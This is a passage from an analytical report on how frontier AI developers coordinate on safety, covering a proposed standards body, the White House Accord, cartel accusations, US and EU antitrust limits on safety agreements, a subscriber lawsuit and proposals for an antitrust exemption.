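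If Amodei is right, developers contribute partly because they compete for staff and reputation, and bargaining has little to do with it. Bargaining could even do harm, because firms that agree on a common level of safety have less reason to outdo each other, as in Schinkel and Spiegel's model of sustainable products. However, Amodei runs the company that gets the credit in this account. OpenAI's announcement also came after the White House Accord, which included a request for outside auditors. We therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic, keeping its promise to the White House or responding to its own scandals.

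### A standards body planned by three companies

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies had begun private talks before Amodei published his essay calling for coordination. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said they had been going on for several weeks.

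The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a fuller account, in which 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned functions:

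- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

All four would be useful to every developer, so the aim is inclusive. The third could also fix a weakness in the earlier pledges, which were easy to keep because nobody had defined what they required.

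The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. A US government centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources. This choice matters more for contributions than any other. Writing standards takes a modest staff, but testing every leading model takes a lot of computing power and expert time, and would require an agreement on how to split the cost. The three companies have not published a budget or a cost-sharing formula.

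Membership was also undecided. The sources did not expect Meta and many developers of openly available models to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. A company left out could still read the Authority's standards and use its published tests, so it would be in the position of developer C, which does better by letting A and B pay.

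The model for the Authority is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a law, the Authority could punish only companies that had agreed to this by contract, so a company could avoid punishment by not joining.

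The three companies first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, the plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 instead stresses public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Both explanations may be true.

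Meta's opposition would matter more for a slowdown than for a testing body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for tests without Meta and still gain from them. If those three slowed down and Meta did not, Meta could take their customers. The pact in the delay example failed for the same reason when one firm stayed out.

### The charge of a cartel

Critics suspect that the leading companies want standards to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote, in a post quoted by The Straits Times, that "the dispute is over who writes them." People in the industry told The Information of a similar worry, that developers of open models would have little say in standards that might later apply to them.

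The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing the approval process for generic medicines so that no generic ever reaches the market. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. A slowdown that applied equally to all developers would tend to preserve their current ranking, which would benefit Anthropic.

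The companies reply that cooperation on safety is normal. Lehane gave the example of airlines, which have long cooperated on safety, and said that OpenAI did not need a waiver from competition law for such work. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture regulators, and says it has supported regulation despite this. It also counts in the three companies' favour that they first sought federal oversight, which a secret cartel would be unlikely to do. This evidence is not conclusive, because large firms can also benefit from government rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow.

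Both sides can be partly right. A published test is an inclusive good even if a self-interested company wrote it. If every developer must pass an expensive test before release, the cost is minor for Google but may be serious for Cohere. The effect on competition therefore depends mainly on who has to take the tests, who pays for them and whether smaller developers have a vote, none of which the companies have announced.

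### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both signed, regardless of their earlier views on a new regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

According to Mascellino, the Accord asks each company to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

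Only the promise to meet clearly concerns shared safety work. An audit of one company's controls mainly benefits that company and its customers, unless the company publishes the findings. The audits also lower the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, so rivals benefit somewhat. The Accord sets no limit on the speed of development and creates no common fund. These omissions may explain why it got six signatures, including those of companies that opposed stronger measures.

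President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other", but the Accord's four layers make each company responsible for policing itself.

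The government has since added some pressure. It set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that at its first meeting in October ordered a report on AI risks and assigned a vice chair, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The group also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

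In December the six companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that no date applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor even if the auditor never finished a report.

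In another pledge that same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for responsible development, known as the Dumfries House Principles. The agreement followed two months of negotiations that began with an invitation from King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles.

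*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow CAISI to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a law would give each company its own reason to comply, as the permit rule did for oil containment. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the bill had just one Republican backer in early December.

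The December deadlines will be a cleaner test of bargaining than anything the developers have done so far. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators in, so they can meet much of the Accord by continuing what they were doing. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will be more informative. If they hire independent auditors and let them publish their findings, while comparable companies that did not sign do neither, the Accord will probably be the reason.

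## Legal evidence: which safety agreements competition law permits

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what they can agree on. Much of bargaining theory assumes that the parties can sign a binding agreement, but courts do not enforce illegal contracts. If two developers unlawfully agreed to delay their models and one released early, the other could not sue. It could only retaliate in the market, as members of secret cartels do.

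Legal risk can also stop a deal that might have been lawful. In the earlier example, three firms agreed to a delay and each gained 12. Suppose that if they lost in court, the court would find that each had cost its customers 10. American courts triple the damages in antitrust cases, so each firm would pay 30. The pact is no longer worthwhile if the firms think they have more than a 40% chance of losing the case.

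### Banned outright or judged by effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output usually fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

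Both tests require an agreement. A company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but state attorneys general and private customers can sue too, so an administration cannot protect companies just by promising not to prosecute. Informal encouragement from officials does not make an agreement legal either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it probably gives the companies little protection if they later agree on something the Sherman Act prohibits.

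### Protection for research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, lowers the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their venture, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. A jointly funded testing laboratory should qualify easily.

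The Act does not protect agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it would not protect an agreed delay. It also suits formal contracts better than quick, informal cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that researchers who discover a flaw in several companies' models may need to contact their counterparts immediately.

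Organisations that develop standards get similar protection if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give smaller developers a say. This protection does not cover the companies that take part.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they go ahead with an agreement. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply covers only the department's present intentions, and the process often takes months. Felstead suggests that developers may avoid asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

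In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) objects that this removed useful "safety zones", including one for joint research. The leading AI developers may not have lost much, because the general zone covered only collaborations with at most 20% of a market, and the research zone required at least three independent rival research efforts. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Their 2014 statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information remains in force, as the free-market think tank CEI notes.

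European Union law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those whose benefits to technical progress and consumers outweigh the harm. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, but not agreements that limit output. Competitors with a larger combined share can still cooperate on research, but they must assess for themselves whether they meet the general exception.

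The European Commission's guidelines also treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is fair and compliance is voluntary. The last condition is a problem for AI safety, because a voluntary release standard does little to restrain a careless developer. The Commission made the same distinction in the German carmakers' case, accepting their common filler neck but not their promise to hold back.

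### From a research fund to an agreed delay

The table sorts the agreements that developers might make by how US competition law would likely treat them. Courts have not ruled on most of them, so the assessments are estimates.

| Agreement | Olson's category | Likely legal test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research fund or laboratory | Inclusive | Rule of reason, with limited damages after notification | Low |
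| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports | Inclusive | Rule of reason | Low, if the companies keep prices and release plans out of it |
| Common tests and voluntary standards | Inclusive, unless they keep rivals out | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| Common conditions that a model must meet before release | Mixed | Uncertain | Moderate to high |
| Agreed delay or limit on pace | Exclusive, with a shared safety benefit | Probably illegal *per se* | High |
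| Delay required by law | Exclusive, with a shared safety benefit | None, because there is no private agreement | Very low |

Shared release conditions are hard to classify under competition law because required testing can also delay a release. Just Security gives the example of a recent executive order that asks companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear losing customers if they did so alone. If they all agreed to wait longer, they would be both cooperating on testing and restricting output.

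How companies organise a delay also affects the legal risk. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others pause similar work. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small. If the developers sign a contract with each other to pause, a court may well treat it as illegal *per se*. In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a rival's failure. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market.

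Felstead also identifies a dilemma. A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, but these features also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. The law is therefore hardest on the arrangements that make restraint believable in bargaining theory. The separate deals that Anthropic and OpenAI have made with outside evaluators largely avoid this problem, because neither company promises to slow down.

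Legal risk closely follows Olson's distinction, because both depend on whether the parties are restricting a market. But an inclusive aim does not protect an agreement from antitrust liability. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The code was meant to protect everyone, but the steel makers used it against a competitor, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they could be liable.

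The law also gives little weight to the shared benefit of a delay. The three firms in the earlier example gained from their pact because it made a disaster less likely, not because it raised prices. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". So a delay might fail even under the rule of reason if safety is the only benefit the companies can cite. Felstead suggests that, although companies can't count on it, a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders.

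### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly. They want to represent other subscribers as well, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

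The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. In the complaint, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also use the companies' discussion of antitrust law against them, citing Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days after Amodei's statement, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs do not claim in the complaint that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

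The same statements also have a more innocent reading. Amodei asked for a waiver before limiting the pace of progress, which implied that the companies had not yet agreed to do so. The talks that Lehane confirmed were about safety, and press reports describe plans for a standards body, which is much easier to defend than a pact on speed. Companies that publicly support the same policy have not necessarily agreed to carry it out together. OpenAI did halt a model release that month, but it did so ten days after the plaintiffs sued.

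The case had no reported ruling by early December 2026, so it is still weak evidence of what the law permits. It does show that public talk about pace can quickly lead to a lawsuit. If the court accepts the plaintiffs' theory, the kind of paired announcements that can slow a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model could count as an illegal agreement, and talking about pace would carry legal risk.

### The request for a waiver

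Amodei and Altman may disagree less than the lawsuit suggests. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, while Altman thought safety work could start without an antitrust waiver. Both can be right, because common tests and incident reports probably don't need a waiver, but limits on the pace of progress probably do.

The government was skeptical of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. By October the administration's view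 had hardened, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the government were also hostile, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Some members of Congress had already proposed an exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect companies that share information or resources to reduce certain serious AI risks, including help with building biological weapons and loss of human control over an AI system. It would also protect agreements to delay a model's development or release, as long as the companies notify the Justice Department first.

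A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost solely to reduce those risks. This would be hard for a market leader if a delay also preserved its lead. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. The bill would therefore allow companies to agree on a delay, but some of those that signed could still face legal risk.

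Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president a narrower tool. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow those agreements a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Felstead mentions it as a possible route for AI safety. Using it would require the support of an administration that has so far shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption.

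### What the Chamber's experts recommended

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety should get special legal treatment. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a survey of professional opinion.

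Those who wanted no change said American law has long disfavoured exemptions. One thought a standards organisation could handle safety under the existing rules. Another argued that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and that the government should regulate AI directly.

Supporters of guidance wanted quick business review letters that would reassure companies and set limits. They worried that an exemption from Congress would soon be outdated, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. One added that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, citing the *Professional Engineers* case.

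The panel offered little support for an exemption. One respondent wrote that explicit coordination needs either an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope". Just Security makes a stronger case for an exemption, arguing that guidance binds neither private plaintiffs nor the states. Enough doubt remained after the agencies' 2014 cybersecurity statement that Congress passed an exemption in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The *Buist* suit supports this point, since federal guidance would not have prevented four subscribers from suing.

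### What legal fear has stopped

There is little sign that antitrust law has limited developers' funding of shared safety work. They paid into the Frontier Model Forum's fund and the UK's Alignment Project without an antitrust exemption. The law would also treat a $100 million fund much like a $10 million one, so fear of antitrust law does not explain why their contributions have been so small.

The evidence that antitrust concerns limit cooperation is stronger for information sharing. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. He said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to detect it, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". These companies lose money when Chinese rivals copy their models, so they have a strong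 commercial reason to cooperate. Legal fear is therefore a more plausible explanation for their silence than free riding.

But people who want an exemption also have a reason to emphasise this fear. People who helped develop the Schiff–Banks bill wrote the Just Security article that cites Meserole's testimony. They also concede that rivalry between the companies may limit cooperation. The fear has not stopped all cooperation. The Forum's agreement to share safety information, OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, and the talks about a standards body all came after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. The research group ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that three of the companies had also begun to share information about distillation, though they were unsure how much the law allowed.

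Fear of competition law is most likely to have affected agreements about the pace of development, where the legal risk is real and Amodei asked for protection. The companies also have commercial reasons not to slow down. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but none did. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would pause too. A legal waiver would not remove that doubt, but it would let the companies negotiate commitments and inspections that might.
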